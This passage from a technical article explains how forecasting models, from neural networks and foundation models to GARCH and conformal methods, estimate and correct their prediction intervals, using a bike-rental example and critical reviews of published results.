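A bank's model and an outside GARCH model estimate the same risk from different information. Many machine-learning forecasters now estimate their own uncertainty by giving a spread with every forecast. They calculate the spread from the inputs, so it can widen before anything has gone wrong. If the spread were always right, an operator could identify the unreliable days from the system's output and would hardly need GARCH.

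### How a neural network learns a spread

A neural network that forecasts one number can have a second output for the variance of its error. Let x be the inputs for a given day, μ(x) the forecast and σ²(x) the variance output. If the errors are normally distributed, the negative log-likelihood of the outcome y is

½ × [ln 2π + ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/σ²(x)].

Apart from the constant, this is the loss that econometricians minimise to fit a GARCH model. GARCH(1,1) computes σ² from a formula with three coefficients, whereas here a network with thousands or millions of weights computes it. Training changes the weights to minimise the average loss over the training data.

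This produces larger variances where errors are larger. If S is the average squared error on all training days with the same inputs, and the network gives those days a variance of v, their average loss is ½ × (ln v + S/v) plus a constant. The slope with respect to v is ½ × (1/v − S/v²), which is zero when v = S. The loss is therefore lowest when the variance equals the average squared error on those days, so nobody has to label the difficult days in advance.

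Suppose the bike company's squared errors average 4 on rainy days and 1 on dry days. Leaving out the constant, the average losses are:

| Stated variance | Rainy days | Dry days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.26 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.82 |

If half the days are rainy, the best single variance is 2.5, which gives an average loss of 0.96. A network that outputs a variance of 4 on rainy days and 1 on dry days lowers the average loss to 0.85.

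The learned variance is often too small, because it reflects the network's errors on its training data. A large network can memorise the training outcomes, and when an error is exactly zero, the loss keeps falling as the variance shrinks. Developers usually stop training early and set a minimum variance to prevent this. The network can also treat fixable errors as noise. The loss divides each squared error by the variance, so once the variance for rainy days has risen, those days have less influence on the forecast, and the network may never learn how rain affects rentals.

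The idea of training a forecaster to predict its own uncertainty is more than thirty years old. Nix and Weigend (1994) trained a network with a variance output in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of the Target Probability Distribution*. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed *deep ensembles*, which combine several such networks that start from different random weights. Salinas and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAR*, trained one network on many related series, so that it could use the sales of older products to estimate the spread of a new product's sales.

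Many newer networks output a Student's t distribution instead of a normal one. Tepelyan (2025), in *Enhancing OHLC Data with Timing Features*, trained one at Bloomberg to forecast the next minute's change in a share's average price from the previous 20 minutes. On the last weeks of 2021, its average negative log-likelihood was 0.41, compared with 1.28 for a fixed normal distribution with the variance of the training data. That baseline is easy to beat because the middle half of the test outcomes spanned only 0.56 training standard deviations, while the fixed normal implies 1.35. Even a fixed distribution with a narrower centre and heavier tails would have achieved part of the improvement.

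### Current inputs and recent errors

Predicting variance from inputs is most useful when the inputs show that large errors are likely. If the bike company's network has trained on several heatwaves, it can widen its range as soon as the weather service forecasts another, whereas GARCH widens its range only after the first large miss. But the fare cut doesn't change the date or the weather, so a network that uses only those inputs keeps its old spread however many forecasts miss, while GARCH widens its range the day after the first large miss.

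Deng, Shen and Chan (2026), in *Nonparametric GARCH*, measured how much an informative input can improve forecasts of the daily variance of eight American stocks. They scored the forecasts with QLIKE, which is based on ln F + R/F, where F is the forecast variance and R is the realised variance. This is the likelihood loss with a better measure of volatility in place of the squared error. A network that used past returns and variance estimates had an average QLIKE of 2.76. Adding the previous day's option-implied volatility, for the stock and for the market as a whole, reduced the loss to 2.47. Another type of network barely improved with the same information, from 2.70 to 2.68, so a useful input does not guarantee a better variance forecast.

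Many networks take recent outcomes as inputs and can learn volatility clustering from them. Share returns are nearly unpredictable, so the outcome is almost the same as the forecast error. The two differ more for bike rentals, which are largely predictable. To respond to its own errors, a network needs its past forecasts as well as the past outcomes.

### Hybrids of GARCH and neural networks

The simplest way to use both kinds of information is to give the network the output of a GARCH model. Kim and Won did this in 2018 with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a series step by step and uses gates to control how much of the past it keeps. *Learning volatility-adaptive forgetting via GARCH-modulated LSTM for stock price forecasting* (2026) reports that their average error was 37% below that of the best earlier hybrid. It adds that most hybrids since then still treat volatility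 as one more input. In its own model, GARCH volatility instead changes how quickly the network forgets.

GARCH can also play this role in forecasters that aren't neural networks. *GARCH-FIS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) forecasts prices with rules about vague categories, such as "far above the moving average". The GARCH volatility sets the width of the categories, so the rules become coarser in turbulent markets.

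Deng and colleagues go further and replace the GARCH formula itself with a network that calculates today's variance from recent returns and recent variances. The difficulty is that nobody observes the past variances, so they estimate them in rounds:

1. Start by giving every day the same variance.
2. Train a network to predict each squared return from the preceding returns and the current variance estimates.
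3. Replace the variance estimates with the network's outputs, and go back to step 2.

Deng and colleagues fitted the models to data from 2016 to 2023 and tested them on 2024 and 2025. The network had the lowest average QLIKE across the eight stocks, though it did better than GARCH on Nike (2.78 against 2.95) and worse on the railway company Union Pacific (1.74 against 1.64). The choice of stocks probably favours the network, because they picked the eight whose returns showed the strongest patterns that GARCH-type models had not captured.

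### Foundation models against econometric models

A *time-series foundation model* is a large network trained on many unrelated series, such as electricity use, retail sales and weather. It can forecast a new series "zero-shot", meaning without further training, from a window of that series' recent values.

These models express uncertainty in several ways. Lag-Llama outputs a Student's t distribution, and Sundial generates samples of possible futures. Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 output nine *quantiles*, from 10% to 90%. An outcome should fall below the 10% quantile 10% of the time and above the 90% quantile 10% of the time, so the range between them is an 80% interval.

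A network can learn to predict the quantile at level q by minimizing a loss that weights each unit of underprediction by q and each unit of overprediction by 1 − q. At the 90% level, the loss penalizes underprediction nine times as heavily per unit as overprediction, so the best prediction is the value that only 10% of outcomes exceed. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But a network that predicts only nine quantiles between 10% and 90% doesn't give a 1% value at risk, and its intervals can have the uneven local coverage that Cho and Matteson found.

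The best foundation models forecast market volatility about as well as econometric models do. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* compares nine zero-shot foundation models with eight econometric models on 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The figures below are average QLIKE losses relative to the logarithmic HAR regression, so a value below 1 indicates a better forecast than that benchmark.

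| Model | One day ahead | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative error model | 1.016 | 1.043 | 1.134 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Chronos-Bolt (larger version) | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

The multiplicative error model is the model in the comparison closest to GARCH. It uses the same 1980s formula, with yesterday's realised volatility in place of the squared error. Tiny Time Mixers, which is the smallest foundation model and has fewer than a million weights, beat it by about 3% at one day and 13% at one month. Lag-Llama did far worse than the multiplicative error model at one day. An operator who picks a foundation model without testing it could easily get worse forecasts than the simpler model would give.

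Even the lead of Tiny Time Mixers over logarithmic HAR at the two shorter horizons comes from the overall level of its forecasts. Every model's variance forecasts were too low, with realised variance 3 to 72% higher on average, partly because squaring an average volatility gives less than the average variance. Multiplying each model's forecasts by the average ratio of realised to forecast variance in its own record removes the lead. Correcting for past errors therefore helped as much as choosing the best foundation model.

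Further training may help. Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, tested Google's TimesFM on 21 stock indices from 2000 to 2021. It was a reasonable baseline without any training on this data. After repeated retraining on the newest data, it significantly outperformed traditional models, including a version of GARCH that uses realised variance. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) compares TimesFM with several GARCH models at miss rates from 1 to 10%. Goel and colleagues summarise TimesFM's performance in that comparison as similar to or better than that of the best econometric models.

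Forecasting market volatility differs somewhat from predicting when one's own forecasts are unreliable. The 50-asset comparison scored only the volatility forecasts and ignored the spread that each foundation model put around its forecast.

### DeRegiME: a mixture of uncertainty regimes

A single variance output may combine quite different situations. Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026), in *DeRegiME*, describe a forecaster with up to 16 regimes, each with its own spread and its own tail weight. It treats the outcome as the sum of a forecast, a structured error and noise:

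y = μ + δ + ε_r.

The main forecast μ is the same in all regimes. The structured error δ is the part of the error that resembles errors in similar situations. The model estimates δ with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that assumes similar cases have similar values. The noise ε_r follows a Student's t distribution whose spread and tail heaviness depend on the regime r.

A part of the network called the gate looks at the recent past and assigns each regime a weight, and the weights sum to 1. For a given δ, the distribution of the outcome is

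π₁·t₁(y) + π₂·t₂(y) + … + π₁₆·t₁₆(y),

where π_r is the weight of regime r and t_r is its Student's t distribution. The model then averages over its uncertainty about δ. The same weights decide which past situations count as similar when it estimates δ. The gate learns separate weights for each step ahead, so a shock can dominate the near forecasts and fade from the distant ones. In a standard Markov-switching model, the regime probabilities also change with the horizon, but only in the way that today's probabilities and the fixed chances of switching dictate.

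Wood and colleagues tested DeRegiME on ten datasets. Four record the condition of electricity transformers, and the others cover electricity demand, road traffic, weather, exchange rates, influenza-like illness and the Nasdaq share index. The model usually forecast the next 24 steps from the previous 336. They compared it with a network that outputs a single Student's t distribution, using three designs for the part of the network that reads the past. Averaged over the datasets and designs, DeRegiME reduced the negative log-likelihood of unseen outcomes by 20.3% and the squared error of the forecasts by 4.7%. It also improved a score that measures the accuracy of the whole distribution by 3.0%.

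The 20.3% is misleading because a negative log-likelihood can be close to zero or below it. On one transformer dataset, the score fell from −0.106 to −0.301 with one of the designs, which counts as a 184% improvement. That dataset accounts for half of the overall figure. In absolute terms, the published scores improved by about 0.06 on average, so DeRegiME gave the actual outcomes about 6% more probability density. It did worse than the simpler network in 8 of the 30 comparisons, including one of the three on the Nasdaq, where the test years included the pandemic crash. Wood and colleagues also ran GARCH and Markov-switching models but didn't report their scores.

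The regime weights may be more useful to an operator than the gain in accuracy. A large weight on a regime with a wide spread or heavy tails marks a high-risk state. Weights divided among many regimes suggest a transition or an ambiguous situation. In the illness data, outbreaks activated a heavy-tailed regime, and the weights for the British pound shifted abruptly at the start of the eurozone debt crisis. The weights can also help diagnose errors. If the forecasts are accurate but outcomes fall outside the intervals too often, the fault lies in the spreads or tails of the regimes.

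Wood and colleagues selected these examples as illustrations and didn't measure how many crises the weights would miss or how many false alarms they would raise. Because the weights must sum to 1, the gate has to assign even an entirely new situation to regimes it learned in training, possibly calm ones. The regime numbers are arbitrary, so an alert tied to "regime 3" has to be set up again whenever somebody retrains the model.

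### Noise in the outcome and gaps in the data

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, such as whether a particular tourist decides to hire a bike, and more training data would not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data and would shrink if the company collected more examples of the right kind.

Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, use linear regression to show the difference. The error of a new forecast is the noise in the outcome plus the error in the estimated line. An interval based only on the spread of past residuals leaves out the second part, so it is too narrow when the sample is small. With one input, the variance of the second part is the noise variance multiplied by

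1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²,

where n is the number of past cases and x̄ is their average input. Suppose the bike company fits a line to 100 days with an average temperature of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. At 15 °C the multiplier is 0.01, and at 40 °C it is 0.26. Even this assumes that the relation is still a straight line at 40 °C, which nobody has checked.

A network's variance output has no such term. The likelihood loss fits the output to the squared errors at inputs in the training data but doesn't constrain it elsewhere, where it is whatever the fitted function gives. Suppose cold days are harder to predict, and the learned standard deviation falls from 800 rentals at 0 °C to 400 at 25 °C. If the function continues to halve every 25 degrees, it gives about 260 at 40 °C, so the stated uncertainty is smallest in a heatwave absent from the training data.

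Deep ensembles address this by comparing networks. The variance of an ensemble's forecast is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their forecasts around the common mean. If five networks each predict a standard deviation of 260 at 40 °C, but forecast 9,000, 9,400, 9,900, 10,300 and 10,900 rentals, the combined standard deviation is about 715. But networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. After the fare cut, their inputs would still be familiar, so they would probably all give the old forecast. GARCH would react because its squared errors include both noise and ignorance, though it can't separate the two.

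### Stated uncertainty after a shift

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several methods of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They gave image classifiers pictures with increasing blur, noise and other distortion, and checked whether the stated probabilities matched the classifiers' accuracy. With every method, the probabilities matched accuracy less well as the distortion grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data was a poor guide to calibration on distorted data. Ensembles performed best overall, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

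Recent simulations of volatility also show stated uncertainty becoming less accurate after a change, and suggest training on recent data as a remedy. Deng and colleagues generated series in which the scale of the variance more than doubled during the training period, then scored forecasts made after the change. They measured how far each forecast's QLIKE loss exceeded that of the true variance, multiplied by 100. This excess loss was 8.9 for GARCH and 11.3 for their network when every training day counted equally. The network's excess loss fell to 3.1 when it used only a recent window of the training data.

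Parrella and Wu simulated 500 series of 250 days from each of two GARCH processes, one with stable coefficients and one in which the coefficient a drifted down from 0.10 and b drifted up from 0.55. Each method gave a 95% interval for realised volatility over the following five days. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell inside each method's intervals.

| Method | Stable coefficients | Drifting coefficients |
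|---|---|---|
| GARCH(1,1) | 90.4 | 93.4 |
| LSTM alone | 92.2 | 87.2 |
| LSTM with GARCH inputs | 84.4 | 92.6 |
| LSTM with GARCH inputs and two corrections | 90.6 | 95.4 |

The LSTM without GARCH inputs was the only one of these whose coverage fell under drift. Drift may not explain the whole drop, because the two processes also differ in average volatility and chance alone could move each figure by two or three points. The two corrections have a clearer effect. One draws future shocks from the model's past standardised residuals instead of a normal distribution, and the other widens the interval according to how far earlier outcomes fell outside their intervals. Both use past errors to adjust a forecaster that had been estimating its uncertainty from its inputs.

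## Correcting a forecaster's intervals from its recent errors

An operator can correct a black-box forecaster's intervals using only its past forecasts and their outcomes. One way is to count how often outcomes fall outside the intervals and widen the intervals after each miss. The other is to compare the size of the errors with the forecaster's stated uncertainty and use a GARCH model to forecast the size of the next error. Counting misses has a guarantee that holds for any data, but it reacts slowly. A GARCH model reacts to a single large error, but its intervals can stay wrong indefinitely if the errors don't behave as the model assumes.

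### Starting from a fixed margin

The counting methods build on split conformal prediction, which gave the bike company its margin from the 80th of 99 sorted errors. The general method uses a *score* that measures how badly a forecast missed. It calculates the score for past cases that the forecaster did not train on and finds the value that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. The new interval contains every outcome whose score would not exceed that value. If the score is the absolute error, all intervals have the same width. If the score is the distance by which the outcome fell outside the forecaster's own interval, the correction adds the same amount to each end, so the differences in width from day to day remain. When the n past cases and the new one are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

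Stocker and colleagues simulated series that lack exchangeability. They set a 90% margin from 300 observations, tested it on the next 300, and repeated this 50 times for each type of series. Coverage stayed close to 90% when the series had volatility clustering, but fell to about 84% when the average rose by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test. However, the bursts of volatility were very brief. The variance was 0.4 plus half the square of the last value, so a burst lost half its strength at every step. Coverage averaged over 300 forecasts would also hide short runs of misses.

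### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the list of past scores but change the miss rate used to read off the margin. Their rule is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the miss rate the operator wants, α_t is the one in use at step t, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast α_t moves. After a miss, α_t falls and the next interval is wider. After a hit, α_t rises and the next interval is slightly narrower.

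With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Ten straight misses move α_t only from 0.10 to 0.055, although a correct 90% interval would produce such a run by chance about once in ten billion tries. If the past errors are normal with standard deviation 1, this change in α_t widens the margin from 1.64 to 1.92.

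GARCH reacts much more strongly than adaptive conformal inference to the size of an error. In the earlier worked example, one error of 4 raises the GARCH forecast standard deviation from 1 to 1.58, which widens a 90% margin from 1.64 to 2.60. Adaptive conformal inference would widen the margin to 1.67, whether the error was 2, 4 or 40.

The difference matters after a lasting change. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles and the list of past scores stays the same, α_t takes about 70 steps on average to fall to 0.02, and the intervals still miss about a quarter of outcomes at that point. Operators usually take the scores from a moving window, so the new errors also enter the list and speed up the correction.

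### What the long-run guarantee is worth

The appeal of the rule is that its long-run miss rate is right for any sequence of outcomes. The proof is short. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so it cannot miss and α_t must rise. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and α_t must fall. Hence α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

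α_(T+1) = α_1 + γ × (αT − number of misses in T steps).

Since the left side can't go far, the number of misses can't stray far from αT. Gibbs and Candès conclude that the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

For a starting value of 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.905/5, or about 18 percentage points. Lowering it to one point takes 18,100 steps, which is almost 50 years of daily forecasts.

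The same equation gives a tighter limit on excess misses, the error that operators fear most. Such misses push α_t down, and it starts only 0.105 above its lowest possible value, so misses can exceed the expected number by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. Over 1,000 steps, that means at most 121 misses, a rate of 12.1%. The looser limit applies only when the intervals miss too rarely.

The guarantee is weak over short periods. All 21 of the allowed extra misses could fall in the first 100 steps, making 31 misses instead of 10. If a quiet spell had raised α_t to 0.2 before a 100-step period, the limit for that period would be 51 misses. The guarantee also covers only the number of misses, so a forecaster that gave an infinite interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth would have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

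The interval can also become infinite in practice. If α_t starts at 0.10 and γ = 0.005, this takes 23 straight misses. The bike company can't use an infinite interval to plan its vans, but it is an unmistakable warning. Even before that point, α_t is convenient to monitor, because a value far below the target means that recent errors have been large compared with those in the list.

### When GARCH was the model that failed

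Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of daily squared stock returns from a GARCH(1,1) model, refitted each day to the last 1,250 returns (about five years). They scored each forecast by dividing its absolute error by the forecast variance. They then compared intervals that always used the 90th percentile of the last 1,250 scores with intervals that used the adaptive level.

With the fixed level, coverage over two-year periods moved far from 90%. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, it fell sharply in the 2008 crisis. If the GARCH model had been right, the scores would have had the same distribution every day, and the fixed level would have kept coverage near 90%. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed within the range that independent misses at a 10% rate would produce. That range is narrow, since the standard deviation of coverage over 500 independent days is 1.3 percentage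 points.

Gibbs and Candès tested 12 stocks and chose to show four on which the fixed method clearly failed. They found that the adaptive method did well on all 12. Their selection therefore exaggerates how often GARCH needs this kind of correction, but probably not how well the correction works. Someone who uses GARCH as a monitor could add the same counter to check the GARCH model.

### Choosing how fast to react

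A small γ reacts too slowly to a sudden change, and a large one makes the intervals swing between too narrow and too wide. The best value depends on the score and on how fast conditions are changing, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2023) explain in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* that if the stock forecasts' errors are not divided by the GARCH variance, every change in volatility shifts the scores, and the rule needs a larger γ to keep up.

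Their self-tuning version runs eight copies of the rule in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. The largest step takes α_t from 0.10 to below zero after a single miss. Each day the method finds the largest miss rate at which the interval would still have contained the outcome, and gives each copy a loss based on how far its α_t was from that value. It then averages the copies, giving more weight to those that did well recently. This uses more information than a count of misses, because a near miss and a bad miss give different losses.

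On the four stocks, the self-tuning version's local coverage was almost indistinguishable from what independent misses would produce, with or without division by the GARCH variance. In simulations, it adjusted to sudden changes faster than an earlier method that weighs old and new performance about equally, but it did slightly worse when nothing changed because it never stops adjusting. Its long-run miss rate can also be slightly off target with the constant settings that Gibbs and Candès recommend.

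Bastani and colleagues had objected that such rules may get good coverage just by alternating between intervals that are too wide and intervals that are too narrow. If so, coverage would be too high whenever α_t is low and too low whenever it is high. When Gibbs and Candès grouped the stock forecasts by α_t, they found coverage near 90% in most groups, which is good evidence against the objection for these data.

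*Quantile tracking* is simpler still. It adjusts the margin directly instead of the miss rate:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where q_t is the margin and η is a step size in the units of the outcome. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) introduced it as one part of a larger controller, which can also respond to the running total of misses and to a forecast of the next score. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several of these controllers, since their settings affect both coverage and width.

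Suppose the bike company adjusts its 80% margin with a step of 50 rentals, about 5% of a typical summer error. A miss widens the margin by 40 rentals and a hit narrows it by 10. If the company enters June with a margin of 1,000 and needs 1,590, closing half the gap will take about six weeks on average, nearly half the summer.

### Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals

Cho and Matteson use the size of each error as well. Their Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals (VCPI) work as follows.

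1. Summarise the forecaster's stated uncertainty in one number. VCPI finds the normal distribution, centred on the forecast, whose quantiles best fit the forecaster's own. Its standard deviation is the stated spread.
2. Divide each of the last 256 errors by the spread stated for it.
3. Fit a GARCH model to these standardised residuals. VCPI tries six versions, which combine ordinary, GJR or exponential GARCH with normal or skewed Student's t errors. It keeps the one whose coverage is closest to the target on the latest fifth of the record, then refits it to all 256.
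4. Forecast the standard deviation of the next standardised residual, and multiply the stated spread by it. The fitted error distribution then determines how many of these corrected standard deviations the interval extends on each side.

If the errors are normally distributed, the correction factor of 1.3 widens the 80% interval for the festival Saturday in the earlier example from about ±1,150 rentals to about ±1,500.

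VCPI fits a separate model for each number of days ahead. Each fit takes a few seconds, which is negligible for a company with a few series, though the full experiments took about 100 days of processor time. The short record is a more serious limitation. The latest fifth of 256 errors is only 51, and an 80% coverage rate measured on 51 independent outcomes has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the choice among the six versions must be partly luck.

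### The theorem about sudden jumps

Cho and Matteson prove that GARCH is likely to set a better margin than quantile tracking just after a large, sudden increase in the standard deviation of the standardised residuals. If the increase is Δ and the operator has seen one error since, the probability that the GARCH margin is closer than the quantile-tracking margin to the ideal one approaches 1 as Δ grows without limit.

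For a large jump, the ideal margin grows in proportion to Δ. The GARCH variance includes the squared error multiplied by a, so the GARCH margin also grows in proportion to Δ. Quantile tracking widens the margin by at most a fixed step, however large the miss.

The theorem covers only the first forecast after the jump, and only very large jumps. It also requires the first error to be typical of the new conditions, meaning its square is within a fraction ρ of the new variance. If the first error is tiny, it gives GARCH no sign of the jump. With normal errors and ρ = 0.5, only about one error in four meets this requirement. Even as ρ approaches 1, the share stays below 85%.

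After a sudden jump in volatility, a GARCH interval can be closer to the ideal width than one from quantile tracking and still be far too narrow. Suppose the standard deviation jumps from 1 to 10 and the first error is 10. With the coefficients from the worked example, the forecast variance rises to 0.05 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.85 = 10.9, so the forecast standard deviation is 3.3, a third of the true value. An interval meant to cover 80% of outcomes covers about 33% the next day. With quantile tracking at the step size in Cho and Matteson's experiments, it covers about 10%.

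The proof also assumes that the quantile-tracking step does not depend on the jump. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a common version in which the step is proportional to the range of recent scores, including the latest. That step grows with the jump, so the theorem does not apply to this version.

### Tests on three foundation models

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that five time-series foundation models were not systematically over- or under-confident. Coverage can be right on average but poor for a whole summer, so Cho and Matteson measured how it varies over time.

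They forecast four daily series with Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM: bike rentals in Washington, the flow of the Colorado River in Utah, electricity demand in New York State and nitrogen dioxide (NO2) in Pasadena, California. At each step, each model received the previous 256 days and forecast the next 16. Their main measure is *local coverage error*, the root mean square difference between the 80% target and the coverage in each run of 100 consecutive forecasts. Independent misses at a rate of exactly 20% would give about 0.04, so a score near that level leaves little to improve.

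The comparison includes two more conformal methods. EnbPI recalculates the margin from a moving pool of errors. SPCI uses a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the quantiles of the next error from the last 20. The table shows the local coverage error of Chronos's 80% intervals.

| Series and days ahead | Uncorrected | VCPI | Quantile tracking | Adaptive conformal | SPCI | EnbPI |
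|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, 1–4 | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| Bike rentals, 9–16 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| Colorado River, 1–4 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.177 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.210 |
| Colorado River, 9–16 | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.272 | 0.263 |
| Electricity, 1–4 | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.159 |
| Electricity, 9–16 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
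| NO2, 1–4 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.159 | 0.173 |
| NO2, 9–16 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

VCPI had the lowest error in 34 of 36 comparisons across the three models and all forecast distances. Both exceptions were NO2 forecasts 9 to 16 days ahead, where the uncorrected intervals were very slightly better. Quantile tracking was the best conformal method in 32 of 36 comparisons, and EnbPI was the worst in all but two. In their discussion, Cho and Matteson instead rank SPCI first among the conformal methods and quantile tracking near the bottom, which does not match their own figures.

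Surprisingly, the conformal methods made local coverage worse than no correction in nearly every comparison. This is probably because they appear to work from the raw errors and so discard the forecaster's stated spread, which already widens and narrows with conditions. VCPI keeps that spread, so its advantage may come partly from GARCH and partly from using better information. Applying adaptive conformal inference to standardised residuals would help separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

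The step sizes also put the conformal methods at a disadvantage. Cho and Matteson used γ = 0.005 for adaptive conformal inference and a step of 0.05 times the average absolute error for quantile tracking. They also tried other values, and the largest gave the lowest local coverage error for both methods on every series. Raising the quantile-tracking step to 0.1 times the average error lowered the NO2 result for Chronos at 1 to 4 days from 0.102 to 0.065, about level with VCPI. Quantile tracking then beat VCPI in eight of the nine NO2 comparisons. Even larger steps might have done better, and the paper did not test the self-tuning version of adaptive conformal inference.

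VCPI still clearly outperforms quantile tracking with the larger step on the other three series. It scores 0.051 against 0.085 on bike rentals at 1 to 4 days, 0.062 against 0.149 on the river, and 0.057 against 0.090 on electricity. On this evidence, the GARCH correction is a good default for short forecasts from these models, but the published results overstate its advantage over the conformal methods.

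### What the correction costs

On bike rentals, VCPI improves local coverage partly by making the intervals wider than necessary. For Chronos at 1 to 4 days, average coverage rises from 79.6% to 82.3%, and the median interval is 6% wider. For TimesFM at 9 to 16 days, average coverage rises from 80.3% to 84.6%, and the median interval is 18% wider, but the local coverage error falls only from 0.080 to 0.077. In the TimesFM case, a company that keeps spare bikes in proportion to the interval width would typically need about 18% more of them for little improvement in local coverage.

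In other cases the extra width is justified. The uncorrected TimesFM intervals for electricity covered only 66% of outcomes at 9 to 16 days ahead. VCPI widened them by about a third, which raised coverage to 80%. For the river at 1 to 4 days ahead, VCPI narrowed the Chronos intervals by 11%, and coverage moved from 82% to the intended 80%.

The benefit generally shrinks as the forecast horizon grows, because a GARCH forecast returns to its long-run level. An operator must also wait 16 days to learn how wrong a 16-day forecast was. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this delay with simulated GARCH errors.

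VCPI can also produce 90% and 95% intervals, which the three forecasters do not supply themselves. These intervals rely more on the fitted error distribution, and they were often too narrow. For the river, VCPI's 95% intervals on Chronos covered 91% of outcomes at 1 to 4 days ahead and 88% at 9 to 16. Adaptive conformal inference covered 95% and 92%, but its median interval was more than three times as wide. An operator who cares mainly about rare, severe errors should therefore check VCPI's coverage in the tails before relying on it.

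### A much larger test with smaller gains

Four series are too few to show how often a GARCH correction helps. In *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) used 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, on subjects from demography to finance. They kept the last 27 years of each series and tested forecasts for the final 12 months, made 1 to 12 months ahead.

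Zaborowski and colleagues used three standard statistical forecasting methods, Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which by default assume that their errors are normally distributed. They compared those default distributions with four corrections. Historical simulation adds past errors to the forecast, keeping their signs, while conformal prediction uses their absolute values. Quantile regression fits each quantile as a straight-line function of the forecast, so the interval can widen when the forecast is high. GARCH uses the recent size of the errors.

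They scored the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which is low when a forecast distribution is both narrow and close to the outcome. Every correction improved the average score, by between 0.02% and 4.59%. The largest gain came from applying quantile regression to Theta forecasts, using errors on the data used to fit the forecaster. With these errors, quantile regression was also best for ARIMA, but historical simulation was best for exponential smoothing.

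An operator outside a black-box system usually has only genuine forecast errors, from predictions made before the outcome. The average gains with those errors, in percent, were:

| Correction | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 2.33 | 1.79 | 3.37 |
| Historical simulation | 2.58 | 1.76 | 3.15 |
| Quantile regression | 3.48 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| GARCH | 1.15 | 0.02 | 1.78 |

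GARCH had the smallest average gain for every forecaster, with either kind of error. It did best at short forecast horizons. With genuine forecast errors, it ranked first for exponential smoothing one month ahead, but some GARCH versions did worse than the default distributions at longer horizons.

These results don't contradict those for VCPI. The GARCH correction here assumed normal errors, while the other three took the shape of the distribution from the data. Monthly errors may also cluster less than daily ones, and the score measures average accuracy rather than local coverage. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that any forecaster's errors have enough volatility clustering to justify GARCH. Engle's test is an easy way to check first. The correction itself is fast, taking Zaborowski and colleagues only about a millisecond per series once they had the forecast errors.

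### Assumptions and guarantees

Adaptive conformal inference needs the outcome of each forecast before the next update, and its users must be able to tolerate an occasional infinite interval. It assumes nothing about the data and guarantees that the miss rate will be close to its target over a long enough period, but not on any particular day or in any particular month.

VCPI assumes that GARCH describes how the size of the standardised residuals changes, and that the residuals divided by the GARCH forecast have a distribution whose shape stays constant. If both assumptions were exactly true and the coefficients were known, each interval would have the right coverage given everything observed so far, which is much stronger than having the right coverage on average over the long run. But the coefficients are estimated from 256 errors, and if the assumptions are false, the method has no mechanism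 for bringing the miss rate back to its target.

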